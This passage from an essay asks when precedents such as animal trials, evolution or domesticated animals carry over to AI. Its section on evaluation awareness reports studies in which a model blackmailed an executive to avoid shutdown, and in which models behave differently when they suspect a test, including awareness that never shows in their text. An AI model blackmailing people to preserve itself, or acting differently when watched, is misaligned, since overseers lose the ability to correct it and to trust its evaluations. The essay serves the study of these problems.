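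Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, did this with AI coding agents. They asked each agent to grade a file of written answers, all produced by one language model but labeled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labeled with a more capable model's name. Because the answers had a single source, a consistent gap in the scores had to come from the labels. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, but not from OpenAI's Codex, so the same change can matter for one system and not for another.

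Nobody can rerun the Cold War without inspections to see whether the superpowers would still reach agreements. Experiments are more useful for claims about how AI systems behave, and for precedents that can be studied in a laboratory, such as mice. But a laboratory result may not hold outside the laboratory, where conditions always differ in some way.

### Adjusting a result for a new population

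Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result from one population holds in another. In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and measure its effect in each age group. They want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

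P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York, the target. do(x) means that researchers gave people the treatment rather than observing those who chose it. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by the size of that group in New York.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug cures 80 percent of patients under 60 and 20 percent of older patients. If 90 percent of patients in Los Angeles are under 60, the overall cure rate there is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If only 30 percent of patients in New York are under 60, the predicted cure rate there is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A critic who says that New York's patients are older has therefore found a relevant difference, and the formula shows how much it matters. If the drug had cured 74 percent of both age groups, the prediction for New York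 would have stayed at 0.74 whatever its patients' ages. A determination rule would require the two cities to match on age, whereas this formula can correct for a mismatch.

The correction depends on assumptions, which Pearl and Bareinboim draw in a selection diagram. Arrows run from each cause to its effects, and square nodes labelled S point to every variable that may work differently in the two populations. In the example, an S node points to age but not to the outcome. The missing arrow represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both populations. A critic who rejects the prediction for New York has to say where another arrow belongs.

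A critic could add an arrow marking a difference to every variable. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the populations would then share no mechanism, so nothing learned in one would help with the other. Someone who calls AI unlike anything before it is in effect drawing this diagram. For diagrams with fewer arrows, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) addresses whether the "commonalities override differences", but an algorithm can't test whether the diagram itself is right.

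A measured difference that is harmless in itself may be a sign of another that matters. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't affect how people respond to the treatment, but they vary with age. The researchers can ignore a difference in scores if New Yorkers learn languages earlier and the two cities have the same mix of ages, but if the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the cure rate may change. The scores could be identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

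The formula also assumes that the treatment doesn't change z. A drug can't change a patient's age, but it can change their cholesterol. If z is cholesterol, the weights have to be the shares of patients at each level after they take the drug.

Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats, or possible obstacles, makes them look careful, while stating an assumption invites criticism. A critic who points out a difference between AI and a precedent without naming the assumption it is supposed to contradict is declaring a threat of this kind.

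### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Leaving an arrow out of a selection diagram requires evidence, which can be hard to get when nobody can experiment on the target. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised a version of this problem about animal research. To know that a mouse is a good model for a drug's effect on people, researchers seem to need to know how the drug works in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the mouse.

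The philosopher Daniel Steel answered this in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) with a method he called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the precedent. They then compare the precedent with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. They can often skip the early stages, because a difference there that affects the outcome should also show up later.

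One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to people. Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that can attach to DNA and cause mutations. Mice have another enzyme that neutralizes most of this compound before it reaches the DNA. Researchers could test for this protection in human liver cells without exposing anyone to the poison or comparing other traits such as diet and lifespan. They found that people resemble rats more than mice at this stage.

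Steel replies to LaFollette and Shanks that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. A researcher can learn how human liver cells handle aflatoxin without knowing how many people will get cancer from it. But the researcher has to choose the right stages to compare, and a difference at a stage nobody thought to check could still undermine the inference.

*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best analysis so far of inferences from one population to another, but says it is in the same spirit as older accounts of analogy. The paper also suggests that such inferences may sometimes work without process tracing. Franklin's inference about lightning and pointed metal seems to be an example, because he knew of no mechanism whose stages he could compare.

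### How often animal results hold in people

Meperidine relieved pain in people as it had in animals, but we can't tell from one success how often animal results carry over. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate from 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent a randomized trial, and 5 percent approval.

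The 5 percent doesn't measure how often inferences from animals to people succeed. Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. A treatment can also work in people but go unapproved because it has serious side effects or no company pays for the final trials. For 49 treatments, about three in ten of those that reached people, the first animal study appeared after the first clinical trial, so it could not have predicted that trial's result.

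People also misdescribe the figure. *The 5% Problem*, an article about how other researchers have used it, calls it the share of treatments successful in animals that then win approval. Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments tested in animals, whether or not the tests succeeded. If some of those treatments failed in animals, the share among the successful ones would be higher.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people, but this figure can be high even when the results for individual treatments disagree. For each treatment with at least five animal studies, they divided the share of animal studies with positive results by the share of clinical studies with positive results, and pooled these ratios. Suppose one treatment succeeds in every animal study and half of the human ones, a ratio of 2, and another succeeds in half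 of the animal studies and every human one, a ratio of ½. If both count equally, the usual way of pooling ratios gives 1, which looks like perfect agreement. The figure also leaves out treatments that nobody tested in people, and researchers presumably choose the most promising treatments for human trials.

The choice of what to count can greatly change the result. An earlier review, *Animal to human translation*, describes a study of 101 articles that promised new treatments or preventive measures on the basis of animal data. Clinical trials tested 16 of these, and 12 had a positive result, which is 75 percent of those tested but only about 12 percent of all 101. A more recent review of treatments for injuries, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that 20 percent of 1,257 studies in small rodents led to human trials. Of the 83 drug therapies it classified that had reached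 such trials, only 3, or 3.6 percent, were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury in question. Another 29 had approval for a different condition, and counting these as successes would raise the rate to 39 percent.

These rates are a good reason not to rely on a single animal study, but they don't show which difference between animals and people causes the failures. Some of the likely causes have little to do with species. Ineichen and colleagues mention that researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while stroke patients are typically old and have other illnesses. Animals also received drugs sooner after a cardiac arrest, in about 9.5 minutes compared with about 19.4 for people.

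Researchers can test the effect of delay by giving the drug to one random group of animals after 9.5 minutes and to another after 19.4. If the benefit disappears in the second group, delay could explain the failure in people, and the drug might still help patients who get it sooner. If the benefit remains, they should look at age, other illnesses or species biology.

Researchers also need to specify which outcome they are predicting when they test whether a difference matters. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. That difference mattered for predicting the drug's safety but not its effectiveness.

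### Do tests of AI predict real use?

When a safety test produces an alarming result, critics often reply that the test was artificial, so it is weak evidence of how AI systems will behave in real use. The same objection applies to reassuring results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) points out that safety tests rely on the assumption that a model's behaviour in a test is informative about its behaviour in use. This assumption can fail if the model responds differently to prompts that look like tests. Researchers call a model "test-aware" when its text or internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

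Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" included a scenario in which a model handled a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless he changed his plans. Anthropic sorted the runs of one model, Claude Opus 4, by whether it had written that the scenario was real or a test. Blackmail was much more common when it had written that the scenario was real.

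Anthropic did not assign runs to the two groups at random; the model's own reasoning determined which group each run belonged to. Something else in that reasoning could have affected both the remark about a test and the decision to blackmail, so the comparison does not establish that a belief in the scenario made blackmail more likely.

Suppose the model reasons at length in some runs and briefly in others. In the long runs, it has more opportunity to mention a test and to find an alternative to blackmail. In the invented figures below, it blackmails in 10 percent of the long runs and 60 percent of the short ones, whether or not it mentions a test.

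| | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes that it is a test | 8 of 80 blackmail | 12 of 20 blackmail | 20 of 100 |
| Model writes that it is real | 2 of 20 blackmail | 48 of 80 blackmail | 50 of 100 |

The last column shows a gap of 30 percentage points, although calling the scenario a test has no effect. The order of events could also be misleading if the model's reasoning rejects blackmail before mentioning a test as an additional reason. Researchers have to change test awareness themselves to find out whether it affects behaviour.

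### Changing the prompt

The simplest way is to change what the prompt says. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. The two versions of a task were the same except that one named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other an invented one, such as Test University. A model called QwQ carried out 36.2 percent of the tasks with real names and 69.7 percent of those with invented names. The other two models they tested also complied more often with the invented names. For this behaviour, an obviously artificial test would make a model look *worse* than a realistic one. (Forging a transcript from a university that doesn't exist is also less harmful, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with test awareness.)

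The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model mentions a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in agentic misalignment scenarios. Most of these models almost never mentioned a test. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Researchers could therefore include such an instruction in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the rates of blackmail, though the instruction might also affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

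### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and change the model. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was reasoning about being tested. They then altered some of the model's parameters to strengthen or weaken that pattern of activity, a technique known as steering. In one set of prompts, 17.7 percent of QwQ's responses showed awareness of a test before steering. Steering in one direction lowered the share to 0.8 percent, and steering in the other raised it to 57.9 percent.

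The table gives the percentage of the harmful tasks in the 150 pairs that each model carried out.

| Model and task | Less test awareness | Unchanged | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real names | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ, invented names | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3, real names | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3, invented names | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen, real names | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
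| Distill-Qwen, invented names | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, increasing test awareness led to more harmful actions, and reducing it led to fewer. In Qwen3, reducing awareness roughly doubled the rate of harmful actions, while increasing it had little effect. Whether detecting a test makes a model behave better or worse therefore depends on the model. All three models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems.

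The study also shows that an unrandomized split can mislead. In an earlier set of harmful prompts, QwQ carried out 16.4 percent of tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8 percent when it treated the task as real. Abdelnabi and Salem think the tasks in the second group were less harmful. When they steered the models on the same prompts, they saw no significant change in how often the models complied. They caution that the AI judge scoring these responses may have missed partial compliance, so they used the 150 pairs, where they could check automatically whether the model had produced a document.

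Anthropic has run similar experiments on its own models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features, including some associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. The effect was smaller in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing test awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations.

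Anthropic gives two interpretations of the result for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Or it may recognize misuse partly by suspecting that it is being tested, in which case it would have the same suspicion about a real criminal's request.

To decide between these using Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, let z be whether the model suspects a test. Even if z has a large effect on behaviour, the test result needs no correction for it when harmful requests in real use raise the suspicion as often as the tests do. The correction is large only if the suspicion is much rarer in real use. Researchers can measure the effect of z by steering, but they also have to look at real conversations to learn how common the suspicion is there. Abdelnabi and Salem's results suggest that it may not be rare, since 43 percent of the cases in which QwQ showed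 awareness came from prompts with realistic names.

### What the steering changes

Steering may change several features at once, when an experiment should change only one. Abdelnabi and Salem's edits changed how often models suspected a test and how often they treated a task as hypothetical. In Qwen3, steering in either direction increased compliance at least slightly, so editing the parameters may itself have weakened the model's refusals. An edit of the same size in a random direction would help to check this.

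There may also be more than one kind of test awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from its remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3, responses with the first kind of remark complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than responses with the second. This comparison again sorts responses by what the model wrote, so it doesn't prove that the remarks caused the difference. But if they did, steering that increased both kinds could have a large effect on individual responses without changing the overall compliance rate.

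A model's text is also a poor measure of its internal activity. Heidari and colleagues built a classifier that reads the internal activity of six open-weight models. At its best layer, it separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts showed no sign in the text of awareness of being tested. The correlation between the internal signal and the text was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a random direction. Steering the signal made three models mention tests more often, so the signal and the text are connected, but sorting runs by their text could still put many in the wrong group.

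In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams created the difference themselves by training models to write more type hints, which are notes in code about the kind of data it uses, when a prompt looked like a test. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until they could no longer detect any mention of a test. The model still used type hints more often in the test-like prompts, by 7.0 percent, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3 percent. Testers who search a model's reasoning for the word "test" would miss this behaviour, but they could find it by comparing the code the model writes for matched test-like and ordinary prompts.

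## Uneven standards in arguments about AI risk

Parallel cases, historical records and experiments can help show whether a difference matters, but people choose which comparisons to test with them. Suppose there are ten bad comparisons between AI and something else, five alarming and five reassuring. Someone who dislikes the reassuring ones tests those five, rejects them all, and never looks at the others. Each rejection is correct, but this person now thinks that every remaining argument points to danger.

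Alexander, who popularized the proves-too-much reply, also popularized the term "isolated demand for rigor" for this habit. The demand may be reasonable in itself, but it is unfair to make it of one argument and not of others that would also fail it. Treating two comparisons differently isn't necessarily unfair, because one may be better. It is unjustified when a person rejects one comparison because of a kind of difference but dismisses the same kind of difference in another without giving a reason.

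### Barnett's charge

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued that people who warn about AI often pick comparisons for the image they evoke instead of looking for the most natural one. He listed ten examples, including Stuart Russell's superior alien species, Norbert Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice, and Ezra Klein's coders who cast spells without knowing what they will summon. He accepted that comparisons can help explain an unfamiliar idea, but thought these ones "establish almost nothing of importance" about how real AI systems work and leave listeners with a detailed picture that no credible model supports. He wanted anyone who uses a comparison as evidence to first search for all the relevant cases, whether or not they support the argument, and work out how often the outcome occurred.

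Barnett's list also includes Hinton's remark about nuclear war. One commenter complained that Barnett had presented his examples without their context. The context matters for Hinton's remark because he was arguing that rival governments could reach an agreement, and he could argue that without establishing anything about how AI systems work. Barnett's criticism would be fair if Hinton had used nuclear weapons to predict the behaviour of AI.

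### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Barnett's main example comes from an interview in which the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Ajeya Cotra about useful mental pictures of AI. She compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be cute and charming, she said, but however well people raise it, it "could just tear off your face when it's an adult."

Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever "would have been equally valid." He suspected that the dog would have undermined her thesis. He agreed that the chimpanzee analogy shows that a well-raised AI *could* turn on people, but he saw no strong reason to prefer it to the dog analogy for showing that this was plausible or for giving listeners a general model of AI.

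A commenter replied that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each one took a long time. Barnett answered that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas AI developers select for it using gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on a training task. He thought this looked much more like breeding dogs than like taking an animal from the wild.

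Barnett's answer is good because it identifies a feature that could produce the outcome. If developers select for friendliness, the number of species that nobody has domesticated is weak evidence about AI. But AI differs from dogs in a relevant way: breeders could watch adult dogs and breed from the friendly ones, so people know how golden retrievers turn out, but nobody has yet seen how a much more powerful AI behaves. Cotra's warning was about an animal whose behaviour changes once it is strong enough to hurt someone. Which animal is the better comparison therefore depends on whether selection during training will still control the system's behaviour when it is more powerful, and people would have to study AI training to find out.

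### "It's like Google Maps"

Barnett also complained that risk advocates pick apart reassuring comparisons but not their own. Later in the interview, Wiblin suggested that people who aren't worried may think of AI as a can opener or a toaster, or, in what he called a more sympathetic version, as a tool that people designed. Cotra suggested Google Maps as an example, then said the real difference is how people make them, since somebody thought about what Google Maps should look like and wrote code that determined it. Barnett agreed that Google Maps is a bad comparison, but asked whether the chimpanzee was much better and whether people shouldn't apply "the same degree of rigor" to it.

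Cotra can consistently use this difference to reject the comparison with Google Maps and keep the one with a chimpanzee, because nobody wrote the code for a chimpanzee either. The same is true of a golden retriever, since breeders choose which dogs have puppies but don't design the puppies' brains. Her objection to Google Maps is fair, but it gives her no reason to choose the chimpanzee over the dog.

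Barnett also objected that the Google Maps comparison is a weak argument to refute, because informed optimists such as the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope and the economist Robin Hanson don't think of AI that way. A commenter answered that lots of people do. Both can be right, since refuting a popular comparison helps the people who believe it but doesn't address the best arguments for optimism.

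### Aliens and domesticated animals

Barnett also reported that he gets much more pushback for comparing AI with domesticated animals than he thinks he would get for comparing it with aliens, at least on forums such as LessWrong, where many people worry about AI. He accepted that AI differs from domesticated animals, but complained that people object to such differences selectively. He pointed out that people have plenty of experience with domesticated animals and with today's language models, which most people already call AI, but none with aliens.

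This is weak evidence of a double standard. Barnett was relying on what he called his "admittedly unreliable memory", and he compared the objections he remembered with objections he only imagined getting. Another commenter suggested that some objectors may simply have disagreed with his point. But the commenter conceded that LessWrong has some partisans who downvote anything that isn't gloomy enough, and thought the reverse was true to some extent on another forum.

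One defense of the alien comparison is that it assumes less about how AI will behave. Aliens could be friendly, hostile or uninterested in us, so someone who compares AI with them may only mean that we don't know what it will do. A comparison with language models is more specific, and could make people overconfident that familiar patterns will continue. Barnett replied that the word "alien" is specific too. It makes him think of beings that share no history or culture with people, and of Hollywood monsters bent on extermination.

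The defense succeeds only if the conclusion is as modest as the premise. Someone who says that AI is like an alien species, so we can't be confident of controlling it, relies only on our ignorance. Concluding that AI won't understand human concepts relies on a specific belief about aliens, and then the difference Barnett raises, that developers train language models on human writing, becomes relevant. People usually compare AI with domesticated animals to show that AI will be safe, so that comparison needs more support from the start, and some extra scrutiny of it is fair.

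### The same charge against optimists

Commenters replied that optimists do the same thing. One cited an essay in which Belrose and Pope argue that AI is easy to control. As the commenter read it, the essay treats aligning an AI as much like raising a person to have good values, but easier because developers can inspect and change all of the AI's parameters. The commenter asked whether an AI would absorb our concepts as a child does, whether people are born with tendencies that make them easier to teach, and whether it matters that AI could become much more powerful than we are. Belrose and Pope seemed to assume that the comparison held without examining these questions.

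The commenter doesn't show that any of these differences makes the comparison invalid. But Belrose and Pope can't answer the questions by pointing to developers' access to parameters. That access gives developers an advantage over parents, but developers may need it to make up for something that children have and AI lacks. If optimists want Cotra to justify her chimpanzee analogy, they should justify the comparison between AI and children to the same degree.

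Barnett's own picture of the future drew a similar complaint. He wrote that AI systems will be "born directly into our society" and "deliberately shaped by us", and that they will work with people everywhere and befriend hundreds of millions. A commenter said that this describes children without using the word. Readers know that children who grow up among people usually turn out well, so they find the picture reassuring. The same sentences would have sounded alarming if Barnett had begun by describing an alien intelligence with unknown goals. The commenter thought a hidden comparison was worse than an open one because readers can't see what to question.

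Barnett replied that he had presented the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument, and added a paragraph to clarify this. This fairly answers the charge of hypocrisy. However, he had also called the picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which is a prediction. Another commenter, who likes the alien comparison, agreed with nearly every sentence of the picture except the claim that engineering will directly determine how AI systems behave. The facts in the picture therefore support neither the comparison to children nor the comparison to aliens, and the reassurance depends mostly on the claim about engineering.

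Well-known sceptics also use comparisons that would fail a strict test. One commenter recalled that the computer scientist Yann LeCun had compared AI to ballpoint pens. Pens never act on their own, so anyone who thinks AI's ability to do so ruins the comparison with nuclear weapons has to explain why it doesn't also ruin the comparison with pens.

### Brains, evolution and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, rejects one comparison with biology and relies on another. In a fictional dialogue from 2021, he criticized attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the amount of computation that brains use. One such attempt was by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach that speed and strong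 AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow by 2010.

Yudkowsky objected that the method proves too much. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can get 20 watts of power. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he argued that they use computation differently too. The date also depends on how much researchers know about building AI and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Nobody could plot either factor on a graph, and he thought that ignorance of any one was enough to ruin the forecast.

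Yudkowsky made the same objection to a 2020 report by Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size and gave a median date of about 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the report's disputed assumptions have held up, and its prediction that AI would keep improving as developers used more computation was correct. But a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky had doubted that simply enlarging the models of the time would take them far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The outcome so far supports his warning about dates better than it supports his doubts about scaling.

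Yet Yudkowsky also uses evolution as a precedent. According to a reader's summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thinks developers can't align AI by gradient descent alone, because evolution, his main example of such a process, failed to make people pursue reproductive success. In the dialogue about dates, he had said that building AI is "just too dissimilar" to evolution producing a brain. A critic can fairly ask why this difference rules out using evolution to forecast dates but not to argue about AI's goals.

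The dialogue contains a possible answer. Yudkowsky thinks people can sometimes predict that something will happen without knowing when. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so he expects researchers to build it eventually, even though he can't say how or when. Evolution could likewise show that a process which selects for one goal can produce minds with other goals, and nobody would have to measure computation to see this. That is a good reason to treat the two comparisons differently, but it supports only the conclusion that training *can* go wrong. To conclude that it almost certainly will, Yudkowsky needs to know more about how AI training resembles evolution, just as Cotra needed to know more about how AI uses computation.

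He has also rejected a reassuring comparison with people. In an exchange with Alexander about whether an AI would learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught", he said that gradient descent won't produce anything like "an evolved human with 7.5MB of brain-wiring information and a childhood." That difference is relevant, because inborn wiring may be part of why children learn to care about other people. But AI training also lacks many features of evolution. A defender could say that human values are a narrow target, so an AI would need most of the conditions that produced them in people, while there are many ways to miss. The defender would then have to support that claim, because both arguments depend mostly on it.

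In 2008 Yudkowsky stated a rule that applies to all of these cases. He wrote that an airplane's resemblance to a bird is not why it flies, and that the Wright brothers' final calculations didn't mention birds. A commenter later objected that the brothers had copied their method of control, twisting the wings, directly from birds. Both points can be true, because the brothers got the idea from birds but relied on their own tests for evidence that it worked. By the same rule, evolution can suggest that training might produce unwanted goals, but the evidence has to come from AI.

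### Do risk advocates spare their own comparisons?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the evolution comparison has come from people who take AI risk seriously. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by an alignment researcher, argues that people will design most of an AI's learning algorithm themselves and be able to read it, even if they find some of its settings by trial and error. In the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, which appeared on LessWrong itself, one participant notes that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, so whether evolution succeeded is a matter of interpretation. These essays show that some people on that side do examine the comparison, but not how often people cite it without examining it.

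*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, presents a clearer double standard. Its character Doomimir doesn't think developers' apparent success in getting today's AI to do what people want bears on whether they can align more advanced systems. He then offers human evolution as empirical evidence. His opponent, Simplicia, who had hoped for research on AI, complains that she has heard about the same "unrelated field" for fifteen years. If today's AI is too different from future AI to be informative, evolution should be too, unless Doomimir can name something that evolution shares with future AI and today's models lack. He might say that evolution produced a general intelligence, which today's models may not be. He would then have to explain why generality matters more than a shared training method.

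Another test for uneven standards is whether people use a comparison for anything except their favourite conclusion. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a contributor lists several matches between evolution and machine learning. Training a model on inputs designed to fool it can make it more robust, but the model then usually performs worse overall. Similarly, bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but ordinary bacteria outcompete the resistant ones when the antibiotic is absent. Such matches suggest that the comparison can do more than predict disaster. They would be better evidence if someone had used evolution to predict the machine learning results before researchers found them.

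### Disputes since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the evolution comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* describes the comparison as their main argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed, and proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection.

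Replacing evolution with breeding as the precedent for AI is a fair way to criticize the comparison, because it does more than point out that AI isn't an animal. Breeders, unlike natural selection, choose a goal, and that could affect whether the goal is achieved. But the critic then has to accept the same questions about breeding that they asked about evolution. Breeding also isn't an entirely comforting precedent, since people who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

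Both sides of the argument over whether AI is a normal technology provide examples of uneven standards. Narayanan and Kapoor discount ChatGPT's rapid growth partly because it was free, but they give cheap access much less weight when it distinguishes AI from electricity, their own precedent. Their reason is that reorganizing takes much longer than acquiring a new tool, which justifies the different treatment if it is true.

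On the other side, the AI Futures Project thinks AI is too different from past technologies for them to be a good guide, yet it compares AI with teenagers learning to drive, even though an AI system isn't much like a teenager either. The project acknowledges this difference by making the comparison conditional on AI learning as efficiently as people do, but it needs evidence that this condition will hold to predict fast progress.

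### Limited time

People have limited time, and one commenter on Barnett's argument said they naturally spend it on bad arguments for conclusions they think are false. Silence about a bad argument for a true conclusion doesn't mean that they accept the argument. (The commenter added that wrongly dismissing the danger would be worse than wrongly fearing it, but the stakes affect how people should act and not whether a comparison holds.)

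The mix of opinion on a forum could by itself make criticism uneven. Suppose 100 people read a forum, of whom 80 are worried about AI and 20 are not. Each has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a bad comparison if they reject its conclusion, and a 2 percent chance if they accept it. A reassuring comparison gets 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 8.4 objections on average, and an equally bad alarming one gets 20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.02 = 3.6. The first gets more than twice as many, although both groups behave in the same way. If 80 of the readers were not worried and 20 were, the numbers would be reversed.

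Barnett could therefore be right about the pushback on LessWrong even if people who worry about AI are no more biased than anyone else. But uneven pushback still misleads readers who judge the two comparisons by the number of objections, because they will think the alarming one is stronger. Limited time is a good excuse for not criticizing an argument, but someone who uses the evolution comparison to support an important conclusion should find the time to check it.

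Another commenter defended selectivity, asking whether anyone had ever accepted all analogies instead of only the useful and relevant ones. The commenter is right that everyone is selective, so a list of the comparisons someone rejects can't show that they are biased. But a person who rejects an opponent's comparison only because analogies are often misleading has given a reason to reject their own comparisons as well. They can keep their own if they name a specific difference that makes the opponent's comparison fail.

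### What a systematic count would need

All of this evidence is anecdotal, because Barnett chose his examples to illustrate his charge and the commenters chose theirs to answer it. To measure how common uneven standards are, a researcher would first have to collect comparisons regardless of how people responded to them, for example by randomly sampling several forums, newspapers and podcasts over a fixed period. The sample should include forums where most people are optimistic, because the calculation above shows how much the audience can matter.

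The researcher would then record each comparison's conclusion and how strongly its author stated it, since a claim that something is likely deserves more scrutiny than a claim that it is possible. For each objection, coders would note which difference the critic named and whether the critic gave a reason it mattered. As far as possible, they should work without knowing whether the conclusion was alarming or reassuring. Two coders should classify the same objections independently, because they may disagree about what counts as a reason. The researcher would also need to know how many people saw each comparison and what they already believed.

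Suppose critics answer 40 percent of reassuring comparisons by merely pointing out a difference, but only 20 percent of alarming ones. A researcher would need about 82 comparisons of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, the gap could exist because the reassuring comparisons were worse.

A researcher would learn the most from people who have judged two comparisons, one alarming and one reassuring, whose precedents differ from AI in the same way. The researcher could ask each person why the difference mattered in one comparison and not the other, and then ask people who disagree about AI risk to rate the answers without knowing who gave them.

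## Why unwelcome comparisons are scrutinized harder, and what helps

Examples from arguments about AI can't show how much of the uneven scrutiny comes from what people already believe, because the comparisons people reject may be worse than the ones they accept. Experiments are better for this, because researchers can show the same argument to people who welcome its conclusion and people who don't. The best-known experiments concern politics and law, and one of them tests how people choose between two analogies.

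### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people accept evidence they agree with at face value and look for faults in evidence they disagree with. From 151 Stanford students, they chose 24 who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither finding had the better method overall.

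The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern:

| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, replication | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Opponents, replication | −0.56 | 2.25 |

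The students in the original experiment first saw only the findings. Opponents of the death penalty said at this stage that the finding that it was a deterrent had moved them 0.4 points towards supporting it. After reading the details of the study, some criticisms and replies to them, they said that the same study had moved them 0.9 points the other way. Supporters' reactions to the study with the opposite finding also reversed, from 0.7 points against the death penalty to 0.7 points in favour. The students may have needed something to object to before they could dismiss an unwelcome finding. If so, a list of differences between AI and a precedent could give people what they need to dismiss an unwelcome comparison.

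There is much weaker support for the experiment's other famous claim, that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Lord and colleagues had no control group and relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views before and after has found that people moved apart. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, similarly found that real polarization happens, but infrequently. People can therefore be unfair to an unwelcome argument and still learn something from it.

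### Searching for a reply

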